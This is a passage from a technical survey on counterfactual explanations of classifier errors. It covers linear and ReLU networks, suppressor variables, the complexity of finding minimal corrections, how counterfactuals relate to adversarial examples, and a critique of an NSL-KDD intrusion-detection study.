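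L1 gives a shorter list. Changing the count or the error rate by one unit removes 2 points from the score, while changing the duration by one unit removes 1, so the smallest correction lowers either the count or the error rate by 1.5. Splitting the change between those two gives the same L1 distance. If the solver picks the error rate alone, the only feature on the list will be one that contributed nothing. L∞, at the other extreme, counts only the largest single change. For this distance, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a formula that moves every feature equally far, here by 0.6.

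Artelt and colleagues warn that minimizing L1 distance can select entirely different features for neighbouring inputs. In a two-class linear model without range limits, this can happen only when features tie, as they do here, because the choice of feature doesn't otherwise depend on the input. With the scaled L1 distance of Wachter and colleagues, the solver selects the feature with the largest product of absolute weight and median absolute deviation.

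Range limits are the main exception to the single list in the two-class case. An error rate cannot fall below zero, and if most connections have no errors, zero may be only 0.2 standard deviations below the average. The first connection's error rate can then fall by only 0.2, which removes 0.4 from the score. The formula spreads the remaining 2.6 over the other two features, giving changes of +0.52 in duration and −1.04 in count, so count is now first. A connection with a higher initial error rate would have more room to lower it and would therefore get a different list.

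When $Q$ is diagonal, every change on the list moves the score in the right direction. Together the changes only just reach the boundary, so undoing any one of them brings back the wrong label. A feature on the list may still be unnecessary, since the L1 correction fixes the label by changing the count alone. An engineer would have to test subsets of the changes to find such alternatives.

### A listed feature that carries no class information

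The error rate in the last example was a reasonable feature to use for detecting attacks, but a correction can also include a feature that carries no information about the class.

Let the class $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the two features be

$$x_1 = y + n + e, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

Here $n$ is noise shared by both features, and $e$ is independent, bell-shaped noise in the first feature only. The second feature alone doesn't help predict the class, but subtracting it from the first removes the shared noise, so the best possible score is $x_1 - x_2 = y + e$. The model makes a mistake only when $e$ outweighs $y$, so the second feature plays no part in any error.

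Suppose $y = -1$, $n = 0.5$ and $e = 1.4$. The features are then $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, and the score is 0.4, which gives the wrong label. With $Q = I$, the correction is −0.2 in $x_1$ and +0.2 in $x_2$, so the two features rank equally. Standardising them barely separates them. If $n$ has a standard deviation of 3 and $e$ of 1, the standardised changes are in a ratio of about 3.3 to 3.

Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the target by itself but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, a 2021 paper on testing explanation methods, traces the term to Horst in 1941 and argues that suppressor variables refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret.

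Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, alerted brain researchers to the problem, since they often read a classifier's weights as a map of where a brain process takes place. In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both channels equally strong weights. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

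The problem is worse in the second example, where two classes have averages of +1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and the same average in the second, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. With $Q = I$, the correction for every error would therefore change the second channel twice as much as the first, and an engineer who kept only the feature that changed most would keep the uninformative one.

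Wilming and colleagues analyse a general version of this problem with two features, bell-shaped noise and any degree of correlation. They prove that the nearest Euclidean counterfactual changes the suppressor whenever the correlation is not zero. In the case they plot, with a correlation of 0.8, their formula for the weights implies that the two features change by almost the same amount. The result also covers several other popular methods, including SHAP. They acknowledge that real suppressors usually carry at least a little information about the class, and say it is unclear how much importance such features should get.

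*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while baseline blood pressure varies with age. A good model then uses age to adjust for the baseline. Suppose the baseline rises with age and the model wrongly predicts the disease. The correction lowers the blood pressure and raises the age. Together, these changes correctly indicate that the blood pressure was high for the patient's age. Someone who reads them separately, as a ranked list encourages, might conclude that the patient was too young.

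Whether the model "uses" $x_2$ in the example above depends on what changes. Editing $x_2$ in the record while leaving $x_1$ alone changes the score, but a change in the shared noise moves both features together and leaves the score at $y + e$. *Explainable AI needs formalization* makes this point about a nearly identical model, whose output is statistically independent of the suppressor. A search for a corrected sample edits the record, so it correctly shows that $x_2$ can change the decision. It gives no evidence that $x_2$ caused the error, and in this example $x_2$ didn't cause it.

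### A distance that takes correlations into account

The suppressor disappears from the list if $Q$ is the inverse of the data's covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The formula for the correction then becomes

$$\delta_i = -\,s(x_0)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)},$$

so each feature changes in proportion to its covariance with the score. In the example, the score $y + e$ has no covariance with $x_2 = n$. The correction changes $x_1$ alone, by −0.4.

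This is the same calculation that Haufe and colleagues recommend for interpreting linear models. They multiply the weights by the covariance matrix to get an "activation pattern", which shows how strongly each channel reflects the extracted signal. In their second example, the uninformative channel's value in this pattern is exactly zero. Brain researchers still use this step. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from brain connections. Research on counterfactuals has considered the covariance-based distance for a different reason. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) discusses it as a remedy for unrealistic counterfactuals that ignore the correlations among features.

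Haufe and colleagues also show that this step is unnecessary when the features are uncorrelated and standardised. If all the features are uncorrelated, the weights and the pattern differ only by each feature's variance, so after standardising, the two distances give the same correction. Features in network records are unlikely to be uncorrelated, because many of them are overlapping counts and rates. Standardising gives them the same variance but doesn't remove their correlations.

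The covariance-based distance, $Q = \Sigma^{-1}$, lists features that vary with the score, even if they have no effect on it. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.8 and the model's weights are 1 and 0. The correction then moves the second feature 0.8 times as far as the first, although the second has no effect on the score. Setting $Q = I$ avoids this problem because it lists only features that affect the score, but some of them may carry no information about the class. An engineer who wants to know what moves the model's decision should therefore prefer $Q = I$, and check the covariances before drawing conclusions about the classes from the list.

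The second distance doesn't reliably identify the cause of an error either. Suppose the second feature is instead an imperfect reading of the shared noise, $x_2 = n + m$, where all the noise is Gaussian and $m$ is independent with the same variance as $n$. The best score is now $x_1 - 0.5x_2$. If $y = -1$, $n = e = 0$ and $m = -3$, the score is $-1 + 1.5 = 0.5$, which is wrong only because of $m$, the error in $x_2$. But $x_2$ carries no information about the class and has no covariance with the score, so the covariance-based correction changes only $x_1$. With $Q = I$, the correction changes $x_1$ by −0.4 and $x_2$ by +0.2, so it includes the faulty feature but changes it less than $x_1$.

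### Why many tiny changes can flip a linear score

An image of a handwritten digit with 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features. Suppose a linear model gives each pixel a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and someone changes each pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score. Each change adds only 0.005, but together they add

$$784 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 3.92.$$

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is hard to see. Shifting the score by the same amount with as few pixels as possible would require changing at least 40 of them, nearly all from fully dark to fully bright or the reverse.

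The changes add up because each one has the right sign. With random signs they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be only 0.14, 1/28 as large. Even random noise with a standard deviation of 1, twenty times the size of these changes, would typically shift the score by 2.8. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* uses this argument to explain why linear models are vulnerable. Changes smaller than the precision of the features should not affect a classifier's output, but enough of them can shift a weighted sum substantially if they all push it in the same direction.

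The argument assumes that the score stays moderate as the number of features grows. With $N$ weights of size 0.1, each feature has to change by $s(x_0)/(0.1N)$. If every pixel supports the wrong class equally strongly, the score grows in proportion to $N$ and the change needed per pixel doesn't shrink. Tiny changes are enough when the evidence from different pixels mostly cancels, leaving a score that is small compared with what the weights could produce.

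A correction can therefore be valid and as small as possible, yet useless to an engineer as a list of changed features. In the digit example, the correction for an error with a score of 3.92 changes all 784 pixels by 0.05, and any ten of them account for just over 1% of it. A network record has only a few dozen features, so each has to change more, and ranking them is more likely to be informative.

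In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear argument as "currently generally accepted" for deep networks as well. The argument's main assumption is that a network is linear around a given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the path from an image to its adversarial copy crossed many linear regions.

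## What can be proved for multilayer networks

The formula for the nearest correction assumes a single set of weights. In a ReLU network, the effective weights connecting the features to the score depend on the input, because the input determines which hidden units are on. Within an activation region, these weights are constant and the network is exactly a linear model. The formula therefore holds for a misclassified input if the nearest part of the decision boundary lies inside the input's own region, but may not hold otherwise.

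### Linear inside each region

Take a network with one hidden layer. Its units receive the weighted sums $W_1x + b_1$, and the score is a weighted sum of their outputs. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Then

$$s(x) = w_2^T D\,(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_1^TDw_2)^T x + \text{constant}.$$

As long as no unit switches, $D$ stays the same, and the network is a linear classifier with weights $W_1^TDw_2$. Repeating the substitution layer by layer gives the weights for a deeper network. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula for any depth and any piecewise linear activation function.

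They also prove that every region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. As long as no unit in an earlier layer switches on or off, each unit's input is a weighted sum of the features, so the unit is on (or off) when a linear inequality holds. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities, one for each hidden ReLU unit.

*DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which presents a fast search for counterfactuals, proves that the closed form works when the straight path from the input to the formula's point stays in one region. That point then lies exactly on the decision boundary, and no closer point would count as corrected under that region's weights. But another region, with different weights, may contain a closer part of the boundary.

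A simple test can sometimes rule out a closer correction in another region. The formula gives the length of the correction, and a similar formula gives the distance from the input to each side of its region. If every side is at least as far from the input as the correction, then all closer inputs lie inside the region, where the score is linear, so no closer correction exists. If any side is nearer, the test is inconclusive.

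### OpenBox and four misclassified clothes

Chu and colleagues' method, OpenBox, records which units are on for each training input, computes the linear classifier for that input's region, and stores it with the inequalities that define the region. It therefore lists only the regions that contain training inputs. A network with $N$ hidden ReLU units has at most $2^N$ on/off patterns, but the units are strongly correlated, so far fewer occur in practice.

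Chu and colleagues ran their main tests on small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained one network to tell ankle boots from bags and another to tell coats from pullovers. Each network had 784 inputs and two hidden layers, with 8 and 2 units, so at most 1,024 patterns were possible. They found 78 patterns in the boot and bag network and 23 in the coat and pullover network. They also trained versions whose weights had to be non-negative and sparse, which made the weights easier to read as pictures. These versions had 3 and 18 patterns, respectively, and almost the same accuracy.

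Because OpenBox rewrites the network instead of approximating it, its predictions match the network's exactly. On images of coats and pullovers, LIME's local approximations gave predictions that clearly differed from the network's, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1. When Chu and colleagues set the highest-weighted pixels of each image to zero, the network's label changed for more images with OpenBox's weights than with LIME's.

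They then used OpenBox to explain four images that the constrained networks had misclassified with high confidence:

- A coat became a "pullover" because the scattered mosaic pattern on the cloth matched more of the pullover weights than of the coat weights.
- A pullover became a "coat" because its white collar and chest matched the coat weights, while its dark shoulders and sleeves missed the most important pullover weights.
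- An ankle boot became a "bag" because it was bright in the upper left corner, where the bag weights are high.
- A bag became an "ankle boot" because it matched the weights for the ankle and heel and missed those for the upper left corner.

The weights in these explanations are exact, but the explanations are a person's interpretation of four chosen images. Chu and colleagues did not edit the collar or the corner to see whether the label would change. The weights are also not specific to the errors. In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, one region held more than 98% of the training images, and that region's linear classifier labeled 89.4% of them correctly. More than 800 misclassified training images therefore had the same weights as thousands of correctly classified ones. The misclassified coat differs from the others in its pixels, so an explanation has to combine the weights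 with the pixel values, as the contributions of a linear model do.

### An average that corrects neither error

In a two-class linear model without range limits, all errors of one kind have corrections in the same direction. One hidden layer with two units is enough to change this. Let $x_1$ be a connection's standardised count and $x_2$ its standardised error rate, and let a positive score mean "attack":

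$$s = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2) - 1.$$

This network flags a connection if either feature is high enough. One normal connection, at $(2, -1)$, has a high count and a low error rate. Another, at $(-1, 2)$, has a low count and a high error rate. Both score 1, so the network wrongly flags both.

In the first connection's region, only the count unit is on, and the score is $x_1 - 1$. The closed form gives the correction $(-1, 0)$, which lowers the count by 1. The nearest side of the region, where the error rate is 0, is also 1 away, so by the test above no shorter correction exists. By symmetry, the correction for the other connection is $(0, -1)$, which changes only its error rate.

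The average of the two corrections is $(-0.5, -0.5)$. Adding it to the connections gives $(1.5, -1.5)$ and $(-1.5, 1.5)$, which both score 0.5, so the network still flags both. In a linear model, two errors with equal scores would have the same correction, so the average correction would bring both to the boundary. Doubling the average would bring both connections here to the boundary, but half of each change would be unnecessary. An engineer who saw only the average would also conclude that these errors involve both features equally, when each involves only one.

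Opposite corrections can cancel completely, as in the network $s = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) - 1$, which flags unusually high or low values. An error at $x = 2$ needs a correction of −1 and an error at $x = -2$ needs +1, so the average correction is zero.

This is a problem for the group summaries of Marino and colleagues, who averaged the deviations of errors from both a multilayer network and a linear model. An engineer could instead sort the errors by activation region before averaging. If two errors share a region and the closed form holds for both, their corrections have the same direction. Sorting is practical for networks as small as those of Chu and colleagues, but a large network may have only one or a few errors per region. Grouping the corrections by direction would avoid the problem without using regions.

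### A gradient that points to the wrong feature

In the next example, the closed form gives a valid correction that is more than twice as long as necessary. Let $x_1$ be a connection's duration and $x_2$ its number of successful logins, both standardised, and let

$$s = 3 - x_1 - 10\max(0, x_2 - 1).$$

A normal connection with average values for both features is at the origin. It scores 3, so the network wrongly flags it. The login unit is off there, so small changes in logins don't affect the score. The gradient of the score is $(-1, 0)$, and its only nonzero component is for duration. The closed form raises the duration by 3 and leaves the logins unchanged, which brings the score to exactly 0.

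Once the logins exceed 1, though, each further unit lowers the score by 10. In that region the score is $13 - x_1 - 10x_2$, and the distance from the origin to its boundary is

$$\frac{13}{\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2}} \approx 1.29.$$

The nearest corrected point is about $(0.13, 1.29)$, so the correction changes mostly the logins. An engineer using the closed form would report that the connection was too short, but the nearest correction indicates that it had too few logins.

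Running the model again would not reveal the problem, because the longer correction is also valid after a tiny extra step past the boundary. Checking the sides of the region does give a warning, since the side at $x_2 = 1$ is only 1 away from the origin and the correction has length 3. Chu and colleagues recommend reading the features that define a region's sides as well as the weights inside it, which here would have drawn the engineer's attention to the logins.

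A gradient search from the misclassified input makes the same mistake. At the origin, neither the score nor the distance term has any slope in $x_2$, so the search never changes $x_2$ and ends near $(3, 0)$. Starting from random points, as Wachter and colleagues do, helps if at least one of those points has a logins value above 1.

Pal and colleagues handle this more systematically. Their search tries changes to single features, including moves to the limits of each feature's range, and computes the local weights at the points it reaches. It then uses those weights to calculate a new step from the original input. Suppose it reaches $(0, 1.1)$, where the score is still 2 and the weights are −1 and −10. Extrapolating linearly back to the origin with these weights gives a score of 13, so the search moves a distance of $13/\sqrt{101}$ from the origin in the direction $(1, 10)$. This takes it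 exactly to the nearest corrected point.

They also compute a limit on how much the score can change per unit change in each feature, anywhere in the input space. In this example the limits are 1 for duration and 10 for logins, so a correction that changes only the duration must change it by at least 3, and one that changes only the logins must change them by at least 0.3. The true minimums are 3 and 1.3. Such limits can rule out corrections that are too small without requiring a search, but the minimum size they give may be far below the size of the best correction found.

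### How hard it is to find the fewest changes

With two features, one can check every region by hand. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study how the difficulty grows for models with only yes/no features in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They ask whether changing at most $k$ features of a given input can change its label. With two classes, changing a wrong label makes it right, so for a misclassified input this is the same as asking whether it has a correction with at most $k$ changes.

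For a perceptron, which is a linear classifier, a greedy algorithm answers the question in polynomial time. Suppose the input has a positive label:

1. For each feature, compute how much the score would fall if the feature flipped. This is the feature's weight if its value is 1, and minus its weight if its value is 0.
2. Sort the features by this number, largest first.
3. Flip the top $k$ features, leaving out any whose flip would not lower the score.
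4. Run the model. If the label has changed, the answer is yes. Otherwise it is no.

A model with weights 3, −5 and −2 and a constant of 6 gives the input $(1, 0, 1)$ a score of 7. Flipping the first feature would lower the score by 3, flipping the second would lower it by 5, and flipping the third would raise it by 2. For $k = 1$, the algorithm flips the second feature and the score falls to 2, so one change is not enough to make it negative. For $k = 2$, it also flips the first, and the score falls to −1. The answer is always correct because the effects of the flips add up, so no other choice of $k$ features can lower the score further.

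For multilayer perceptrons the same question is NP-complete. Running the network is a quick way to check a proposed correction, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time for every network, and most computer scientists think none exists. Barceló and colleagues prove this by turning another hard problem, vertex cover, into a question about a network. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of points that includes at least one end of every line, and the problem is to decide whether $k$ points are enough.

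The construction gives the network one yes/no feature per point of the graph, where 1 means that the point is in the set. ReLU units can act as logic gates. For example, $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Barceló and colleagues combine such gates into a network that gives a positive label exactly when the set is a vertex cover, meaning that every line has at least one end in the set. The empty set, with all features 0, gets a negative label. The smallest number of feature flips that changes this label is the size of the smallest vertex cover, so a fast method for finding minimal corrections would also solve vertex cover fast.

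A triangle shows why the greedy algorithm fails here. Each corner touches only two of the three lines, so a correction needs two flips. Before the final threshold, the network's output is $\max(0,\, t - 2)$, where $t$ is the number of lines touched. This output is 0 whether the set contains no corners or one. Since no single flip changes it, ranking the features by their individual effects gives no information about which pair to flip.

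#### Depth

The NP-completeness result already holds for networks with only a few layers, so it doesn't separate shallow networks from deep ones. To separate them, Barceló and colleagues treat $k$ as a small number and ask how the difficulty depends on it. They use a series of complexity classes based on circuits of increasing depth. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that each class is strictly harder than the one before. If so, the question is strictly harder for networks with $9t + 27$ layers than for networks with $3t + 3$ layers, for every $t \geq 1$. The smallest case compares 36 layers with 6, so the theorem doesn't show that three layers are harder than two. It also assumes that the weights have few digits relative to the number of units.

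#### What the worst case leaves open

These results describe the worst case for each kind of network. The proof uses a network that encodes a graph problem in ReLU units, and a network trained on traffic records may be much easier to search. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest looking for the properties that determine the difficulty in practice.

One such property is the number of changes an engineer is willing to read. With 40 yes/no features, there are 10,700 ways to flip up to three of them, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. There are about 658,000 ways to flip exactly five and about 138 billion ways to flip exactly twenty, but a list of twenty changes would hardly be a useful explanation. The theorem is therefore not much of an obstacle for small tables with yes/no features. Features with many possible values make the number of combinations much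 larger.

How linear and multilayer models compare also depends on the question. Suppose some features are fixed and we want to count the ways of filling in the rest that give a positive label. Finding the exact count belongs to the same class of very hard problems for perceptrons and multilayer networks, but only perceptrons allow an efficient approximation. A fast algorithm also doesn't guarantee an informative explanation, since the nearest correction in a linear model is easy to find but can still include a suppressor variable.

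### What exact solvers can do

Exact search is hard for numerical features too. To certify an answer, a solver has to find a valid correction and then rule out every closer one. Pal and colleagues note that ruling out closer corrections can take much of the solver's time.

One common method gives each ReLU unit a binary variable for whether it is on or off. Fixing all these variables makes the network linear and the remaining problem easy, so the solver is in effect searching through the activation regions. If it leaves some variables unfixed, it can compute a lower bound on the length of any correction in a whole group of regions. When that bound exceeds the length of the shortest correction found so far, the solver discards the group without checking each region.

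Pal and colleagues ran solvers of this kind, with a time limit, on four tabular datasets about credit, income and reoffending. The networks had 2 to 32 layers of 64 units each. Each test case combined one input with one of three distances (L1, L2 or L∞). The solvers certified the nearest counterfactual in 3,448 of the 9,000 cases (38%). Pal and colleagues report that earlier scaling experiments had used networks with at most about 18,000 parameters.

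Their own method, DASH, does not certify that its counterfactuals are minimal, but it can be tested on the cases where a solver certified the minimum. In 82.7% of these, DASH found a counterfactual at most 1% longer than the minimum. In the rest, it found either a longer one or none. The certified cases were probably easier than average, since a solver had finished them in time. Over all 9,000 cases, DASH came within 5% of the best result from any of the fast methods 94.6% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the runner-up, and took a median of 0.061 seconds. This comparison is a weaker test, because the best result was often DASH's own and may not have been the minimum.

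An engineer with a small network and a table of named features can therefore sometimes prove that a correction is the nearest one. For larger networks, the best available evidence is usually that several good searches found nothing closer.

#### Guarantees for a whole set of inputs

Besides nearness, a solver can prove that a set of changes is certain to alter the label even if some of the other features vary. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) look for such changes in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. Their explanations divide the features into three groups: those that take new values, those that must keep their original values, and those that can take any value.

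The paper illustrates its definitions with a classifier that outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, or if $x_3$ is 1. It outputs 0 for $(1, 0, 0)$. Changing $x_3$ to 1 changes the label regardless of the other two features. Changing $x_2$ to 1 also changes the label, but only if $x_1$ stays 1, and $x_3$ can take either value. An ordinary corrected sample, such as $(1, 1, 0)$, doesn't show which unchanged features matter.

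To compute such an explanation, Ignatiev and colleagues first find an input with a different label, then find a set of its features that is sufficient for the new label. The features in this set that differ from the original input are the correction, and the rest must stay fixed. Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks and ensembles of decision trees and found it fast enough for practical use. It generally needed no more changes than popular methods that return a single point.

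The method doesn't use a distance, so it doesn't prove that the correction is the nearest. A complete answer in the sense of David Lewis's closest worlds would cover all the nearest points with a different label. In the example, that answer is "$x_2$ or $x_3$". Ignatiev and colleagues show how to compute such an answer, but warn that the list of nearest points can be exponentially long or even infinite. The guarantee is also only that the label will differ from the original one. With three or more classes, correcting an error would take a version that requires the true class.

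### Corrections too small to see

Even if a search finds the nearest corrected version of a photograph that an image network misclassified, the two may differ only by faint noise, which looks useless as an explanation. Researchers disagree about whether such a correction explains the error or is just an adversarial example.

Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that when the score is linear, and with suitable settings, the method of Wachter and colleagues gives exactly the same answer as two attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's. All three then follow the closed form for linear models. They also compared the methods on neural networks trained on tables of bail and income data, ranking the features by how each method changed them. The average correlation between the rankings from Wachter and colleagues' method and those from DeepFool was 0.97 on the bail data and 0.93 on the income data, where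 1 means perfect agreement.

They also tested an explanation method and an attack that each use a generative model to keep the altered inputs realistic. These two agreed almost perfectly, at 1.00 and 0.98, but agreed less well with the gradient-based methods, at 0.63 to 0.74. The feature rankings thus depended much more on whether a method used a generative model than on whether it was designed to attack or to explain. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether we want counterfactual explanations to resemble adversarial examples, and how a decision maker could distinguish them.

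#### The case that tiny corrections show what the model uses

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples come from "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. According to the summary in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), they found that networks trained on data containing only non-robust features still classified well. Networks trained on images containing only robust features resisted attacks well, even without special training.

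If this is right, a faint correction can faithfully explain an error. Suppose a network classifies a 9 as a 4, and the correction adds a barely visible texture that is common in images of 9s. The network has learned a real regularity in its data, and this 9 had too little of that texture. A person wouldn't have noticed the texture, but the explanation is meant to describe what the model uses.

Later work disputes what these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* questions whether they are useful features, noting that Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from models trained with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a different cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than its internal representation has dimensions, so the features overlap. For example, a network can store three features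 in two numbers as directions 120 degrees apart. Strengthening one feature weakens the readings of the other two by half as much, even if those two have not changed in the image. In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed how well the model resisted attacks. Training against attacks also changed the amount of superposition, both in these models and in the image network ResNet18.

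On this account, a tiny correction could work by exploiting the overlap between stored features, without adding evidence for the true class. The correction would still be faithful to the network, since the overlap is part of how it behaves, but it would reveal a side effect of storage instead of a regularity in the data. The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it stores fewer features and they overlap less. In a test on artificial data with known robust and non-robust features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. Gorton and Lewis say there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism.

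#### The case that they tell a person nothing

Browne and Swift require the changed features to mean something to people, and they argue that corrections of raw pixels cannot meet this requirement. The things a person would mention, such as a wheel or a window, are spread over many pixels differently in each image, so neither a few large pixel changes nor many small ones will pick them out.

Wachter and colleagues suggested that adversarial images fail as explanations because they are not "possible worlds", since no camera would produce them. Browne and Swift answer that some of these images still fool a network after being printed and photographed, and that people see manipulated images all the time. They would prefer to search over a network's hidden units. An explanation might then be that the network would have classified a picture as a car if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been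 more active. They admit that this example is contrived. Many hidden units have no clear meaning. For example, researchers have found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

Freiesleben replies that named features don't prevent adversarial examples. In one of his examples, a loan applicant falsely adds two pets to the form and gets the loan. The number of pets is easy to understand, but it shouldn't affect the decision. This counterfactual is very informative to the bank's engineer because it reveals that the model depends on something irrelevant. But the example supports Browne and Swift on one point, since the engineer can recognise the problem only because the feature has a name.

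Another remedy would be to measure the distance between images by comparing shapes and objects instead of pixels. Freiesleben considers this worth trying but doubts it would be enough. The altered images look almost identical to the originals, so they would also be very close under a distance that matched human judgement, and the search would still return them. He agrees with Ilyas and colleagues that the underlying problem is in the model, which has not learned the robust concepts that people use.

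Freiesleben also argues that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Suppose a loan model ignores gender, and the nearest accepted application differs from the rejected one only in having a higher income. A slightly more distant application has the same higher income and a different gender. If an explanation used this more distant application, it would list gender as a reason for the rejection, although gender had no effect. The limits of exact search therefore matter more for explanations than for attacks. An attacker loses little if a change is 5% larger than necessary, but an engineer may mistake the unnecessary part for a cause.

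#### What a faint correction means for an error

A faint correction that fixes the label is evidence about the model even if no person can make sense of it. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a correction is evidence about the model with whether people can understand it. But the correction may reveal little about why the model misclassified this particular image. The attacks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* needed only equally faint changes to images that the network had classified correctly. If correctly classified and misclassified images are both a faint change away from another label, a small correction doesn't show that the error was a near miss. To find out whether it was, an engineer would have to compare the sizes of the corrections and of the smallest label-changing edits to correctly classified images.

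## Case studies of errors whose cause is not known

Marino and colleagues studied network records, a favourable case because the features have names. But they did not know why their models had made the errors, and neither did the researchers who later tried similar methods on supercomputer measurements and animal photographs.

### The NSL-KDD experiment

NSL-KDD is a public benchmark of network records, a revision of KDD99 that leaves out redundant and duplicate records. Marino and colleagues kept three classes (normal, denial of service and probe), with 124,926 training records and 16,557 test records. They trained a linear classifier and an MLP with ReLU units on batches with equal numbers of records from each class, so that the most common class would not dominate.

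The linear classifier labelled 95.7% of the training records and 93.6% of the test records correctly. The MLP managed 99.5% and 95.5%. On the test set, that comes to about 1,060 errors for the linear model and 745 for the MLP. Marino and colleagues then averaged the deviations for two kinds of error and plotted one chart per model. They read the charts for both models the same way:

| Error | Too high | Too low |
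|---|---|---|
| Normal connection labelled as denial of service | Connections to the same host; connections to the same destination address; share of connections from the same source port | Duration; operations performed as root; successful logins; guest logins; share of connections to different services; connections to the same destination port |
| Denial of service labelled as normal | Login success | Error rates |

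Because the connections in the first group had all lasted zero seconds, Marino and colleagues conclude that the classifier treats zero duration as suspicious. It probably does, but they do not report how many correctly classified normal connections also lasted zero seconds. If nearly all of them did, zero duration would not explain why the model misclassified these particular connections.

These charts leave out categorical features, but a further analysis of the MLP let the search change those too. The search did not change the protocol, but it changed the network service in almost every sample. In most samples, the original service was "private". Marino and colleagues conclude that the model treats this service as suspicious and that the protocol is irrelevant to the errors.

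The unreported coding of the categories could also have produced this result. Suppose each service has a number, and the search adjusts that number and rounds it, so that moving half a step is enough to change the category. NSL-KDD has three protocols but dozens of services, so half a step is a large part of a standard deviation for the protocol and a tiny part for the service. Almost any movement would then change the service, and the new service would be whichever had the next number. A simple check would be to change only the service in each record and run the model again.

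### Whether the two models' explanations agree

Marino and colleagues describe the two models' explanations as qualitatively similar. They compared the charts by eye, and there are several reasons to doubt that the similarity means much.

The linear model misclassified at least 300 more test records than the MLP, so the two models' charts cannot be averages over the same records.

The linear chart also contains very little information about the errors. Apart from the effects of range limits and the third class, a linear model's corrections for one kind of error all point in the same direction, so the chart mostly repeats the differences between the weights for "normal" and "denial of service". If the MLP's chart looks similar, its average correction resembles those weight differences. This resemblance is unsurprising because both models learned from the same data. It might be just as strong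 for the attacks that the MLP caught, but the published charts cover only errors, so readers can't check.

Two models can also have the same average correction when none of their individual corrections match. In the earlier network that flags a high count or a high error rate, correcting each error required changing only one feature, but the average correction lowered both. A linear model could require exactly that average correction for every error, and the two models' charts would then be identical.

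Marino and colleagues base their judgement that the lists match expert knowledge on the high counts, short durations and few logins. The list also includes few connections to the same destination port, and it is less obvious why an expert would expect that in a flood of requests. A fairer test would have asked security analysts to write down the features they expected before seeing any charts.

The evidence that the changes were minimal is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map of high-dimensional data designed to keep close neighbours together. On the plot for the MLP, the corrected samples cover the originals. This suggests that the changes were small compared with the distances between records, but a correction twice as long as necessary could easily appear in the same place. For the linear model, a standard solver could have computed the smallest possible correction for comparison.

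A better comparison of the two models would use the same records and look at them one at a time:

1. Find the test records that both models mislabel in the same way.
2. Correct each record for both models with the same distance and range limits, using an exact solver for the linear model and several starting points for the MLP.
3. Rank the features of each record by the size of their deviation, then compute the rank correlation between the two lists, or count how many of the top ten features they share. Check that the signs match too.
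4. Report how the agreement varies between records, as well as its average.

The result would need a low and a high baseline for comparison. NSL-KDD has 41 features, so two random lists of ten would share 2.4 features on average. For the high baseline, two MLPs trained from different random starting weights would show how much agreement to expect between models of the same type.

The search for counterfactuals may limit how closely two models' explanations agree. In *CANDICE*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) explained the same alarms five times with their own counterfactual method, using four datasets that include NSL-KDD. The top-ten lists from different runs shared 64% to 73% of their features on average, depending on the detector. If repeated runs of one method overlap only this much, an overlap of 70% between two models would be about the highest we could expect.

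### Later intrusion-detection work explains alarms

Later research on intrusion detection still looked for small changes to the input, but mostly not to explain errors. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, call the work of Marino and colleagues the earliest related attempt. They object that it only works on known errors and does not give analysts alternatives they can act on. They instead explain records that a detector classifies as attacks, so that staff can find ways to block similar traffic.

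They compared several methods on three newer datasets, using 1,000 attack records from each. Their own method uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic records, and steers it towards the "benign" class. The table gives the share of attacks for which each method found a valid counterfactual, followed by the average number of features it changed.

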